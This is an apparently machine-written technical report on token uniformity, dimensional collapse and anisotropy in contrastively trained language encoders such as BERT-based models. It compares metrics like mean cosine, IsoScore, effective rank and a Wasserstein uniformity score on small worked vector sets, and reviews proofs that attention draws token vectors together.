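# Token uniformity, dimensional collapse and anisotropy in contrastively trained language encoders

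## What token uniformity, dimensional collapse and anisotropy mean

A language encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that a computer can compare texts by comparing their vectors. Search engines use encoders to find passages that answer a question without repeating its words. Many encoders start as a general pretrained language model such as BERT and then go through contrastive learning, which trains them to give matching texts similar vectors and other texts dissimilar ones.

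The vectors can degenerate in ways that make the comparisons less useful. In token uniformity, the tokens of one text (its words or pieces of words) have nearly the same vector. In dimensional collapse, the vectors vary in only some of the available directions. In anisotropy, they all point roughly the same way. These conditions overlap, and researchers have used the names inconsistently.

Users usually notice the problem when unrelated texts get a high similarity score. In the Hugging Face thread *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, GiliGold compared a sentence about a company's record profits with one about a woman painting on canvas. The pair scored 0.75, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. "Armadillo" and "read" scored 0.79. A user of an OpenAI encoder reported the same problem in *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above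 .68*, where a sentence about a recession and one about tulips scored 0.70.

*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of Latin texts, reports that random pairs of texts from the Vulgate Bible and Augustine's *De Trinitate* had an average similarity of 0.83 under the encoder multilingual-e5-base. Pairs known to match averaged about 0.875, calculated from their mean squared distance of 0.25, so the two averages differ by only about 0.045.

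### Tokens, layers and pooling

An encoder splits a text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The base version of BERT has twelve layers, and its vectors have 768 numbers each. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of the transformed vectors of all tokens in the text. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, then changes each token's vector separately. Skip connections add the input of each step back to its output.

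Averaging token vectors lets each one take in information from its context. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) uses the example of the word "dog" in a sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get at some bacon. A contextual model gives the word a different vector in each sentence. The averaging also creates a constant risk of token uniformity, because vectors become more alike when they are repeatedly averaged together.

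The last layer outputs one vector per token, but most uses need one vector per text, so pooling combines the token vectors into one. Mean pooling averages them. The main alternative keeps only the vector of CLS, a special classification token that BERT places at the start of every input. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compares the two methods on benchmarks of semantic textual similarity (STS), which correlate the similarity of two sentence vectors with human ratings of how close the sentences are in meaning. It reports an average correlation, times 100, of 54.81 for mean pooling of BERT's output and 29.19 for the CLS vector.

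In *Alleviating Over-smoothing for Unsupervised Sentence Representation*, Chen, Shou and colleagues (2023) report 52.24 and 46.70 for what looks like the same comparison. The difference may be partly due to scoring, because Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) found in *SimCSE* that studies evaluate on these benchmarks inconsistently. STS scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

"Similarity" here nearly always means cosine similarity:

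$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because it is a sum over coordinates, a single coordinate with very large values can determine it almost entirely.

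Cosine similarity compares two vectors, but to describe a whole cloud of them, researchers stack the vectors into a matrix and compute its singular values. The sorted list of these values is the singular value spectrum. If the cloud is roughly an ellipsoid, the singular values are proportional to the lengths of its axes. A flat spectrum means that the cloud extends about equally in all directions, and a singular value of zero means that no vector has any component in the corresponding direction.

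The singular value spectrum depends on whether one subtracts the average vector first. Without this step, a cloud of vectors far from the origin has one very large singular value, which mostly reflects the cloud's position. After the subtraction, the spectrum reflects only how the vectors differ from each other.

### The InfoNCE loss

Contrastive training needs pairs of texts that belong together. Each text in a batch has a positive, a text that should lie close to it. The positive might be a paraphrase, or the passage that answers a question. In the unsupervised method of Gao and colleagues it is the very same sentence, which goes through the encoder twice while dropout switches off a different random tenth of the units each time. The positives of the other texts in the batch serve as negatives. For text $i$ in a batch of $N$, the standard loss is

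$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_i^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_j^{+})/\tau}}$$

where $h_i$ is the vector of the text, $h_i^{+}$ that of its positive, and $\tau$ the temperature, a number that the researcher chooses. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner among $N$ candidates, and training lowers the loss by making that pick more certain. The name InfoNCE dates from 2018, according to Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, who trace contrastive losses in general back to 1993.

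The temperature controls how strongly a small difference in cosine affects the loss. Suppose a batch has 64 texts, every positive pair has a cosine of 0.90 and every negative pair 0.75. At a temperature of 0.05, the value that Chen and colleagues use, the loss is about 1.4, so training can still reduce it substantially. At 0.01, the same vectors give a loss of about 0.00002. At a given temperature, the loss depends only on the differences between cosines, because a constant added to all of them cancels between the numerator and denominator.

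This makes sense of the answer GiliGold got from the encoder's developer, who attributed the narrow band of scores to a training temperature of 0.01 and added that only the order of the scores matters for ranking. The arithmetic supports the slightly weaker claim that a low temperature lets training stop while unrelated texts still score 0.75. To explain why they scored high to begin with, one has to look at the pretrained model.

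### How the vectors can degenerate

In complete collapse, the simplest failure, the encoder maps every input to the same vector. This would minimize a loss that only pulled positive pairs together, so contrastive losses include negatives to prevent it.

Dimensional collapse is milder than complete collapse. The vectors differ, but they vary only within a smaller subspace, like dots on a sheet of paper hanging in a large room. Both kinds of collapse concern the set of vectors that the loss compares, one per image or one per text. The term "dimensional collapse" goes back to Hua and colleagues (2021), who studied image encoders trained without negatives. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) showed in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* that it can also happen with negatives. They trained an image encoder with a contrastive loss, collected its 128-number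 output vectors for the ImageNet validation images, and subtracted the average. A number of the singular values had dropped to zero. Because the experiment used images, it doesn't show how often this happens in language encoders.

Token uniformity means that the tokens within a single text have nearly the same vector. For example, in a uniform encoding of "worth the effort to watch", the vectors for "effort" and "watch" would be almost identical. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) used the phrase for the tendency of pure attention, without skip connections or MLPs, to give all tokens of an input the same vector. Token uniformity is also called oversmoothing, a term from research on graph neural networks, where the vectors of a graph's nodes become similar in much the same way.

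Shi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph*, applied the term "over-smoothing" to language encoders. They ran Wikipedia biographies through BERT variants fine-tuned on question answering. In the last layer of two of these models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the average cosine similarity between tokens of the same text was above 0.9. They also point out that similarity is a matter of degree, while the rank of a matrix (the number of its non-zero singular values) is a whole number. A text's token vectors can be almost indistinguishable even when their matrix has full rank.

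Anisotropy means that vectors from different texts lie within a narrow cone, so the cosine similarity between two randomly picked tokens or texts is on average well above zero. In the isotropic case, the directions are evenly spread and the average is zero. Ethayarajh studied words drawn from different sentences, and the same idea applies to pooled text vectors, as in the Latin study.

Anisotropy and dimensional collapse can each occur without the other. Vectors spread evenly around a circle have an average cosine of zero, yet they use only two dimensions out of perhaps 768. Adding the same very long vector to every point in a cloud that fills all 768 dimensions brings the cosine of every pair close to 1 but leaves the differences between points unchanged.

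An outlier dimension is a single coordinate whose values are consistently far larger than the rest. If people were compared by a list of measurements with height in millimetres and every other entry between 0 and 1, any two people would look nearly identical. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calls these "rogue dimensions". In the final layer of XLNet, another pretrained model, it reports one coordinate with a mean of 180, while the other 767 had a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. Because an outlier dimension is a property of the coordinate system, it can affect any set of vectors, though Timkey and van Schijndel looked at tokens across texts. They conclude that a few of these coordinates produce most of the anisotropy in the models they tested, so the narrow cone lies along one or a few axes.

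### Two meanings of "uniformity"

The word "uniformity" has a second, almost opposite meaning in this field. In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, Wang and Isola (2020) scale every vector to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere. They name two qualities of a good encoder, alignment (positives lie close together) and uniformity (the vectors as a whole spread evenly over the sphere). They prove that the contrastive loss favours both as the number of negatives grows without limit.

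Uniformity in their sense is desirable and means that vectors are far apart, whereas token uniformity means that they are nearly the same, which most authors treat as a defect. One paper can use both senses. In *Addressing Token Uniformity in Transformers via Singular Value Transformation*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2022) try to remove token uniformity, then list "uniformity" among the qualities by which they judge the repaired vectors. The phrase "uniformity on the sphere" avoids the confusion.

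### Whether token uniformity and anisotropy are one thing

Yan and colleagues treat anisotropy and token uniformity as nearly interchangeable. They introduce anisotropy as the crowding of vectors into a narrow cone and say this problem "is called token uniformity or information diffusion". Later they call strong anisotropy "the radical reason for token uniformity", which makes it the cause. They do not have to choose between these accounts for their measurements, because they examine the tokens of one input at a time and take a lopsided singular value spectrum as a sign of both.

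Chen and colleagues hold that oversmoothing and anisotropy are related but different. In their usage, oversmoothing makes the tokens of one sentence more similar, while anisotropy gives all pairs of sentences in a dataset about the same similarity score. They argue this from definitions, and the definitions differ both in whether they compare tokens or sentences and in whether they cover one text or many. Anisotropy also applies to tokens, so the useful comparison is between tokens of the same text and tokens of different texts.

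Anisotropy can be mistaken for token uniformity. If the tokens of all texts point in almost the same direction, the tokens within any one text are also alike, so a researcher who looks only within texts will find token uniformity. Token uniformity does not imply anisotropy, though, because each text's tokens could cluster around a different point, far from those of other texts. To correct for anisotropy, Ethayarajh subtracts the average cosine between random words from the similarity within a sentence. In GPT-2's last layer, random words have an average cosine of almost 1, and words from the same sentence are no more similar. In BERT, words from the same sentence are more similar than random words in every layer. Shi and colleagues' figure of 0.9 has no such correction, so some of it may be due to anisotropy.

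The better evidence for a distinction comes from training. *On Isotropy, Contextualization and Learning Dynamics of Contrastive-based Sentence Representation Learning* (Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed, 2022) compared two contrastively trained encoders with the pretrained models behind them. Anisotropy almost vanished in the output layer, while similarity within a sentence rose steeply, to 0.834 in one of the encoders even after subtracting the random baseline. Chen and colleagues are therefore right that the two quantities are distinct, since the same training moved them in opposite directions.

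In this report, token uniformity means that the tokens of one text have nearly the same vector, regardless of where the tokens of other texts lie. Anisotropy means that vectors from different texts, whether tokens or pooled, tend to point in a common direction. Oversmoothing is a synonym for token uniformity, although Chen and colleagues also use it for a different property, the similarity between a sentence's vectors in neighbouring layers. Shi and colleagues include a loss of performance in their definition. This report does not, because the evidence on whether token uniformity hurts performance is mixed. The encoders in which Xiao and colleagues found such similar tokens are also much better at sentence-level tasks than the models they started from.

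## How each kind of collapse is measured

Researchers look for these faults by condensing a cloud of vectors into one number or a short list of numbers. Each measure keeps some facts about the cloud and discards the rest, so vectors with a serious fault can get a perfect score on the wrong measure. Three tiny sets of vectors, small enough to check by hand, bring out the differences:

- The *compass set* has four texts in two dimensions. All tokens of a text share one vector, and the four texts sit at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Its fault is token uniformity.
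- The *shifted set* has four vectors from different texts, (10, ±1, ±1). Its first coordinate is an outlier dimension, which makes the set anisotropic.
- The *padded set* has four vectors from different texts, (±1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, ±1, 0, 0). These are the compass vectors with two zeros appended, so two of the four dimensions stand idle. Its fault is dimensional collapse.

### Averages of cosines

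The usual measure of anisotropy is the mean cosine between vectors from different texts. For $N$ vectors it is

$$A = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

Ethayarajh estimates the average cosine similarity between words from random samples. *KaLM* (2024), a paper on training language models with knowledge graphs, uses the same average for sentence vectors. In the compass set, four of the six pairs are at right angles (cosine 0) and two are opposite (cosine −1), so the mean is −1/3. In the shifted set, four pairs have a cosine of 0.980 and two have 0.961, for a mean of 0.974. Deleting the first coordinate from the shifted set lowers its mean to −1/3.

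When all vectors have length 1, the formula simplifies to $A = (N\lVert\bar{x}\rVert^2 - 1)/(N-1)$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average vector. For a given $N$, the mean cosine therefore depends only on how far the average lies from the origin. It cannot fall below $-1/(N-1)$, which is −1/3 for four vectors and practically zero for thousands. It also cannot detect dimensional collapse when the vectors average to zero, so the padded set scores −1/3, the same as the compass set. The paper that introduced ContraNorm, a normalization layer, reports a collapse in BERT that similarity scores missed.

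Sampling noise is too small to explain large differences between studies' average cosines, even when a study uses only 1,000 pairs of tokens. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the mean of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, sampled 250,000 pairs and found pretrained models much closer to isotropic than earlier studies had. They suspect sampling noise is the reason, since some of those studies used only 1,000 pairs. But Timkey and van Schijndel used 500,000 pairs and still got a mean cosine of 0.885 for the last layer of GPT-2.

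For token uniformity, the average runs over the $m$ tokens of a single text. Chen and colleagues call it TokSim:

$$\text{TokSim} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{u \neq v} \cos(x_u, x_v)$$

Every text in the compass set scores 1. The version corrected for anisotropy subtracts $A$, computed on tokens of different texts.

Ethayarajh's own measure of similarity within a sentence, which Xiao and colleagues adopted, is not TokSim. It averages the cosine between each token and the sentence's mean vector $\bar{x}$:

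$$\text{IntraSim} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i} \cos(x_i, \bar{x})$$

IntraSim gives higher numbers than TokSim because it compares each token with a mean that includes that token. For example, two tokens at right angles have a TokSim of 0 and an IntraSim of 0.71. For tokens of equal length, TokSim is roughly the square of IntraSim. Xiao and colleagues report an IntraSim of 0.834 for a contrastively trained encoder, which corresponds to a TokSim of about 0.7, so they slightly overstate the result when they write that the tokens are 83.4% similar to one another.

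The correction is flawed here too, because it subtracts the average cosine between pairs of tokens from the average cosine between each token and the sentence mean. If any two tokens, from the same text or not, have a cosine of 0.5, a 20-token sentence has an IntraSim of 0.72. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.22, although the sentence's tokens are no more alike than random ones. Subtracting the same baseline from TokSim leaves zero. Some of the extra similarity that Ethayarajh found within BERT's sentences may come from this mismatch.

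### The spectrum and its summaries

One common summary of the singular value spectrum $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ is explained variance, the share that belongs to the $k$ strongest directions:

$$EV_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i} \sigma_i^2}$$

The shifted set has singular values of 20, 2 and 2, so its first direction accounts for 98% of the sum of the squared values. After centring (subtracting the average vector), the singular values are 2, 2 and 0, so the first two directions each account for 50%.

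Centring the vectors helps in measuring dimensional collapse but interferes with measuring token uniformity. If all the tokens of a text have the same non-zero vector, they have a single non-zero singular value, so $EV_1$ is 1. Centring would turn every vector into zeros, because each one equals the average. Yan and colleagues, who study the tokens of one text at a time, therefore do not centre them. They also track the skewness and median of the singular values. In BERT, the median fell from 0.12 to 0.0397 in deeper layers, but no singular value reached zero. A high $EV_1$ does not prove token uniformity, because two tokens with exactly opposite vectors also have an $EV_1$ of 1, although their cosine is −1.

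Explained variance requires a choice of $k$, which makes it hard to compare encoders with different numbers of dimensions. Effective rank uses the whole spectrum instead:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank is $k$ when $k$ singular values are equal and the others are zero. For the shifted set, the shares $p_i$ are 0.833, 0.083 and 0.083, their entropy is 0.566, and the effective rank is 1.76 out of a maximum of 3. After centring it is 2. Some researchers normalize the squares of the singular values, which gives 1.12 here instead of 1.76, so effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention. The number of vectors also limits the effective rank. A batch of 64 texts cannot have an effective rank above 64, or above 63 after centring, however many dimensions the encoder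 has.

### IsoScore and the dispute over what isotropy means

Rudman and colleagues proposed IsoScore as a replacement for the existing measures. It involves these steps for a cloud in $n$ dimensions:

1. Rotate the cloud so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, and list the variance along each one as $\lambda = (\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n)$.
2. Rescale the list to length $\sqrt{n}$, giving $\hat\lambda = \sqrt{n}\,\lambda / \lVert\lambda\rVert$.
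3. Measure its distance from the list $(1, \dots, 1)$, which stands for equal variance everywhere, and divide by the largest possible distance: $\delta = \lVert\hat\lambda - \mathbf{1}\rVert / \sqrt{2(n-\sqrt{n})}$.
4. Convert this defect into a number of dimensions in use, $k = (n - \delta^2(n-\sqrt{n}))^2/n$, and then into a score between 0 and 1, $\iota = (k-1)/(n-1)$.

The steps simplify a good deal. Substituting the first three into the fourth gives

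$$k = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

IsoScore is therefore a count of evenly used dimensions, much like effective rank, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. All three small sets have $k = 2$, but their scores differ because they have different numbers of dimensions available. The compass set has two and scores 1, the shifted set has three and scores 1/2, and the padded set has four and scores 1/3.

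Rudman and colleagues ran six tests on IsoScore and competing measures. They argue that moving, rescaling or rotating the cloud of points should not change a good score. The score should fall towards zero as the variance in one direction outgrows the variance in the others, and rise in proportion to the number of dimensions in use. The sixth test mixes points from a round ball with points from a line through it, and the score should follow the proportions of the mixture. IsoScore passed all six tests. The mean cosine passed only the rotation test, and explained variance passed the tests on moving, rescaling and rotating.

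Rudman and colleagues' result follows largely from their definition of isotropy. They call a distribution isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, and they derive their tests from that. By this definition, a round cloud of vectors far from the origin is perfectly isotropic, however narrow the cone they form. An encoder that produced such a cloud would get a perfect IsoScore, but its users would complain, as GiliGold did, that unrelated sentences look alike. IsoScore measures dimensional collapse well. Rudman and colleagues are right that the mean cosine misses uneven variance, but that does not make it a bad measure of the narrow cone.

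An IsoScore is also a fraction, so it can mislead when encoders differ in size. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, computed it on 10,000 Wikipedia texts and found that larger models tend to score lower. With the search-query prefix added to each text, E5-small (384 dimensions) scored 0.44 and E5-large (1,024 dimensions) scored 0.20. These scores amount to about 170 and 208 evenly used dimensions, so E5-large uses more dimensions despite its lower score. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also note that the score is stable only if there are more vectors than dimensions.

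The same study also reports intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of vectors that may lie on a curved surface. It estimates this from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Intrinsic dimension and IsoScore can rank the same vectors differently. For BERT-large, the CLS vector had an IsoScore of 0.019 and an intrinsic dimension of 20.8, while mean pooling had 0.097 and 17.6, so mean pooling was better by IsoScore but worse by intrinsic dimension. Both results can be correct, because IsoScore uses variance, which depends on the overall shape of the cloud, while intrinsic dimension uses nearest neighbours, which depend on its local structure.

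### The partition-function score

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, took a different route for word vectors. For a direction $c$ of length 1, they add up $Z(c) = \sum_x e^{c \cdot x}$ over all vectors $x$. This sum, the partition function, is about the same for every $c$ if the vectors spread evenly, so they define isotropy as

$$I = \frac{\min_{\lVert c \rVert = 1} Z(c)}{\max_{\lVert c \rVert = 1} Z(c)}$$

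A ratio near 1 means the embeddings are isotropic. Researchers can't test every direction, so they estimate the ratio from the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, which are the main axes of the uncentred embeddings in the rows of $X$.

In a series expansion of the exponential, the first-order term depends on the average vector and the second-order term on the largest and smallest singular values. A score of 1 therefore requires, approximately, a zero mean and equal singular values. When Mu and Viswanath removed the mean and the two or three strongest directions from two sets of word vectors, the score rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe.

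The score's weakness is that its exponential makes it depend on the length of the vectors. The padded set scores 0.79. Shrinking its vectors to a tenth of their length raises the score to 0.998, and lengthening them tenfold lowers it to 0.0002, although their directions stay the same. GloVe's vectors have an average length of 8.30 and word2vec's 2.04, so length may account for part of the gap between their scores of 0.065 and 0.7. Rudman and colleagues also found that the estimate varied between 0.445 and 0.673 when they rotated a single point cloud. In exact arithmetic the eigenvectors rotate with the cloud and the score stays the same, so this variation probably comes from the implementation.

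The mean cosine and the partition function usually agree. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) computed both for BERT and RoBERTa vectors, before and after several transformations, and found correlations of 0.73 or more. Neither measure tracked how well the vectors clustered by topic. The agreement is weak evidence that either measure captures everything that matters, since both respond strongly to the average vector.

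### Measures of single coordinates

The measures so far describe a whole cloud. Others look for faults in particular coordinates, or in pairs of them. The mean correlation between dimensions averages the absolute Pearson correlation $\rho_{jk}$ over all pairs of the $d$ coordinates:

$$R = \frac{1}{d(d-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} |\rho_{jk}|$$

A high value of $R$ means that coordinates repeat each other's information, but a low value doesn't rule out redundancy. Suppose the last 384 of 768 coordinates are copies of the first 384, which are themselves uncorrelated. Half of the coordinates are redundant, but only 384 of nearly 295,000 pairs are correlated, so $R$ is 0.0013. $R$ is also undefined when a coordinate never varies, like the last two in the padded set, because its correlation with any other coordinate is undefined. Finally, $R$ depends on the choice of axes. Vectors along a diagonal line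 have perfectly correlated coordinates, but rotating the line onto an axis removes the correlation.

To find out which coordinates produce a high cosine, Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into its terms. Coordinate $i$ contributes

$$CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$$

and averaging this over random pairs, then dividing by the mean cosine, gives the coordinate's share. Equal shares mean that anisotropy is a property of the whole space. In the shifted set the first coordinate contributes 0.980 to a mean of 0.974, a share of just over 100%, because the other two contribute slightly negative amounts. Xiao and colleagues report shares in the same way and also count how many of the top coordinates it takes to reach half of the total.

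A coordinate can contribute a large share of the mean cosine without affecting which pairs look similar, because a large but constant value adds about the same amount to every cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also delete the top coordinates, recompute the cosines and square the correlation between the old and new values. In the shifted set, the pairs at 0.980 move to 0 and those at 0.961 move to −1. The squared correlation is 1, so the outlier has no effect on the ranking even though it dominates the average. Conversely, a coordinate with a mean of zero and a huge variance barely changes the mean cosine but can determine which pairs score highest.

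The three-standard-deviation rule is a quicker way to flag outliers. One computes the mean $\mu_i$ of each coordinate over many vectors and flags coordinate $i$ if

$$|\mu_i - \bar\mu| > 3s$$

where $\bar\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the $\mu_i$. XLNet's coordinate with a mean of 180 lies more than 27 standard deviations out. The rule needs a reasonable number of coordinates, because an extreme value also inflates $s$. Among $d$ coordinates, none can lie more than $\sqrt{d-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, so the rule flags nothing in ten dimensions or fewer. The 10 in the shifted set lies only 1.41 standard deviations out. Since the rule looks at means, it also misses a coordinate whose values swing widely around zero, unless one applies it to the coordinates' variances as well.

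### Uniformity on the sphere

Wang and Isola's measure of uniformity on the sphere is common in studies of contrastive learning. For $n$ vectors $z_i$ of length 1, it is the logarithm of an average over all pairs:

$$L_U = \log \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} e^{-t\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2}$$

with $t$ usually set to 2. Lower values mean a more even spread, and researchers often report $-L_U$ so that higher is better. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*, list four properties that such a measure should have:

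- Reordering the vectors should not change it.
- Adding a copy of every vector to the set should not change it.
- Repeating every coordinate, so that $z$ becomes $(z, z)$, should make it strictly worse, since the new coordinates are redundant.
- Appending zeros to every vector should make it strictly worse, since the new dimensions are idle.

They prove that $-L_U$ has only the first property. Duplicating the set adds pairs at distance zero, which lowers the score, though only slightly in their test on 1,000 vectors. Repeating the coordinates doubles every squared distance, so the score improves when it should get worse. That part of the proof lets the vectors grow to length $\sqrt{2}$. Scaling them back to length 1 returns the score to its original value, which still violates the requirement. Appending zeros changes none of the distances, so the score stays the same. For example, the padded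 set and the compass set both have an $L_U$ of −4.40.

Their experiments with random vectors show that the failure also occurs outside such special cases. They drew vectors evenly from all directions and set a growing share of the coordinates to zero. Setting 80% of them to zero barely changed $-L_U$, because random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other even in a few dozen dimensions. For an even spread over $d$ dimensions, $L_U$ is about $-4 + 8/d$, so it rises only from −3.96 in 200 dimensions to −3.80 in the 40 that remain after an 80% collapse.

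Fang and colleagues propose to measure instead how far the vectors are from an ideal distribution, using the quadratic Wasserstein distance. This is the least effort it takes to reshape one distribution into another, with effort based on the squared distance that each bit of mass travels. The ideal would be an even spread over the sphere, for which the distance is hard to compute. In $m$ dimensions, however, that spread closely resembles a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/m$ in each coordinate. They prove that the two agree coordinate by coordinate as $m$ grows, and in simulations the match is good from about 16 dimensions. If one also treats the encoder's vectors as normally distributed, the distance needs only their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

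$$W_2 = \sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + 1 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \frac{2}{\sqrt{m}}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{1/2})}$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values of $W_2$ are better. They considered two other distances between distributions, but both require a covariance matrix of full rank, so they fail when dimensions have collapsed. For vectors of length 1, $W_2$ ranges from 0 for an ideal spread to 1.41 for complete collapse. An even spread over a fraction $f$ of the dimensions gives $\sqrt{2 - 2\sqrt{f}}$, whatever the total number of dimensions. The compass set scores 0 and the padded set 0.77.

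Fang and colleagues prove that $-W_2$ has all four properties. They then added $W_2$ as an extra loss term to several methods for training image encoders. These experiments used the CIFAR datasets of small images and no text. For MoCo v2, a contrastive method, $W_2$ on CIFAR-100 fell from 1.07 to 0.28, while $L_U$ fell only from −3.60 to −3.86. Embeddings spread evenly over about 18% and 92% of the dimensions would have the same two $W_2$ values. Classification accuracy rose from 60.27% to 63.68%, compared with 61.21% when $L_U$ was the extra term, and the collapsed directions in the spectrum disappeared. However, alignment got worse, with positive pairs lying further apart. Barlow Twins and Zero-CL, which already had a $W_2$ below 0.25, gained at most 0.28 percentage points in accuracy.

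They acknowledge that their four properties may not fully describe a good measure. One gap comes from the normal approximation. Suppose an encoder maps a thousand different texts onto the four compass points, 250 to each. The mean is zero and the variance is equal in both directions, so $W_2$ is 0, a perfect score, even though each text has become indistinguishable from 249 others. $L_U$ does distinguish this case from an even spread around the circle, giving −1.35 for the four points and −1.57 for the even spread. The second property, indifference to copies, is harmless if the copies are duplicates in the data, but it hides the collapse if they are different texts that the encoder has merged.

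### The three sets side by side

No single metric detects all three faults, as the scores for the three sets show. The shifted set appears twice, before and after centring.

| Measure | Compass | Shifted | Shifted, centred | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokSim | 1 | – | – | – |
| Mean cosine between texts | −0.33 | 0.97 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Explained variance, $EV_1$ | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
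| Effective rank | 2 of 2 | 1.76 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Partition-function score | 1 | below 0.001 | about 0.6 | 0.79 |
| $L_U$ | −4.40 | −0.10 | −4.40 | −4.40 |
| $W_2$ | 0 | 1.33 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

TokSim applies only to the compass set, because the other sets have one vector per text. It is also the only measure that detects a fault there, since all the others give the compass set their best possible value or one indistinguishable from it. The mean cosine and $L_U$ detect the fault in the shifted set but not the one in the padded set. IsoScore and effective rank detect the idle dimensions of the padded set, but IsoScore gives the shifted set the same 0.50 before and after centring, so it does not detect the narrow cone. $W_2$ detects both faults but does not distinguish between them.

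Checking an encoder for all three faults therefore takes at least three numbers: TokSim minus the mean cosine between tokens of different texts, that mean cosine itself, and a count of dimensions, such as the effective rank, computed after centring.

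## Proofs that attention makes tokens alike, and what limits it

Token uniformity comes from attention, the only step in a transformer layer where tokens exchange information. For each token, attention scores the tokens in the text, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The weights form a matrix $A$ with one row per token. Its entries are nonnegative and each row sums to one, so each token's output is a weighted mean of the inputs.

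A weighted mean lies between the points it averages, so repeated attention draws tokens together. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring dollops of paint, which first form swirls and then become a single colour. Lee also notes that softmax weights are never exactly zero, so some mixing always takes place.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose a text has two tokens, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each gives itself a weight of 0.6 and the other a weight of 0.4. One round of attention turns them into

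$$x_1' = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.4\,x_2, \qquad x_2' = 0.4\,x_1 + 0.6\,x_2$$

Their sum stays the same, while their difference shrinks to $0.2\,(x_1 - x_2)$. After five layers, only 0.00032 of the original difference is left.

A real layer also has a residual (or skip) connection. With it, the sum of the two tokens doubles in every layer and their difference grows by a factor of 1.2. The ratio of the difference to the sum is therefore multiplied by 0.6 in each layer, falling to 0.078 of its initial value after five layers and 0.002 after twelve, the depth of BERT-base. The tokens' cosine similarity still approaches 1, but more slowly.

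The example keeps the attention weights fixed, whereas a real layer computes them from the tokens. It also leaves out the learned value matrix, which transforms the vectors as attention averages them.

### The theorem on pure attention

Dong and colleagues proved that tokens converge much faster when the weights depend on the tokens. Take the token vectors after $L$ layers and subtract from each of them the single vector that fits them all best. The size of what remains, the residual $r_L$, is zero exactly when all tokens are identical. For a network with $H$ attention heads (parallel attention computations) in each layer, they show that

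$$r_L \le q^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad q = 4\beta H / \sqrt{d_{qk}}$$

Here $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the weight matrices, and $d_{qk}$ is the number of dimensions in which a head compares tokens. The bound cubes the residual in each layer. If $q$ equals 1 and the residual starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three.

The cube arises because similar tokens produce similar rows of attention weights. If all rows of $A$ were identical, every token would receive the same weighted mean, so the tokens would become identical in one step. The rows differ by an amount proportional to the square of the residual, and the layer multiplies this difference by the residual, which gives the third power.

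The theorem assumes a network without residual connections or MLPs. It guarantees that tokens converge only if $4\beta H < \sqrt{d_{qk}}$ and the tokens start out fairly similar. BERT-base has $H = 12$ heads with $d_{qk} = 64$ dimensions each, so $\beta$ would have to be below 1/6. A rough calculation for random matrices at BERT's usual initial scale gives a $\beta$ of about 4, so the guarantee doesn't cover a network of that size even without residual connections. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is pessimistic. When they removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet and ran 128-token excerpts of Wikipedia biographies through them, the tokens converged rapidly, both before and after training.

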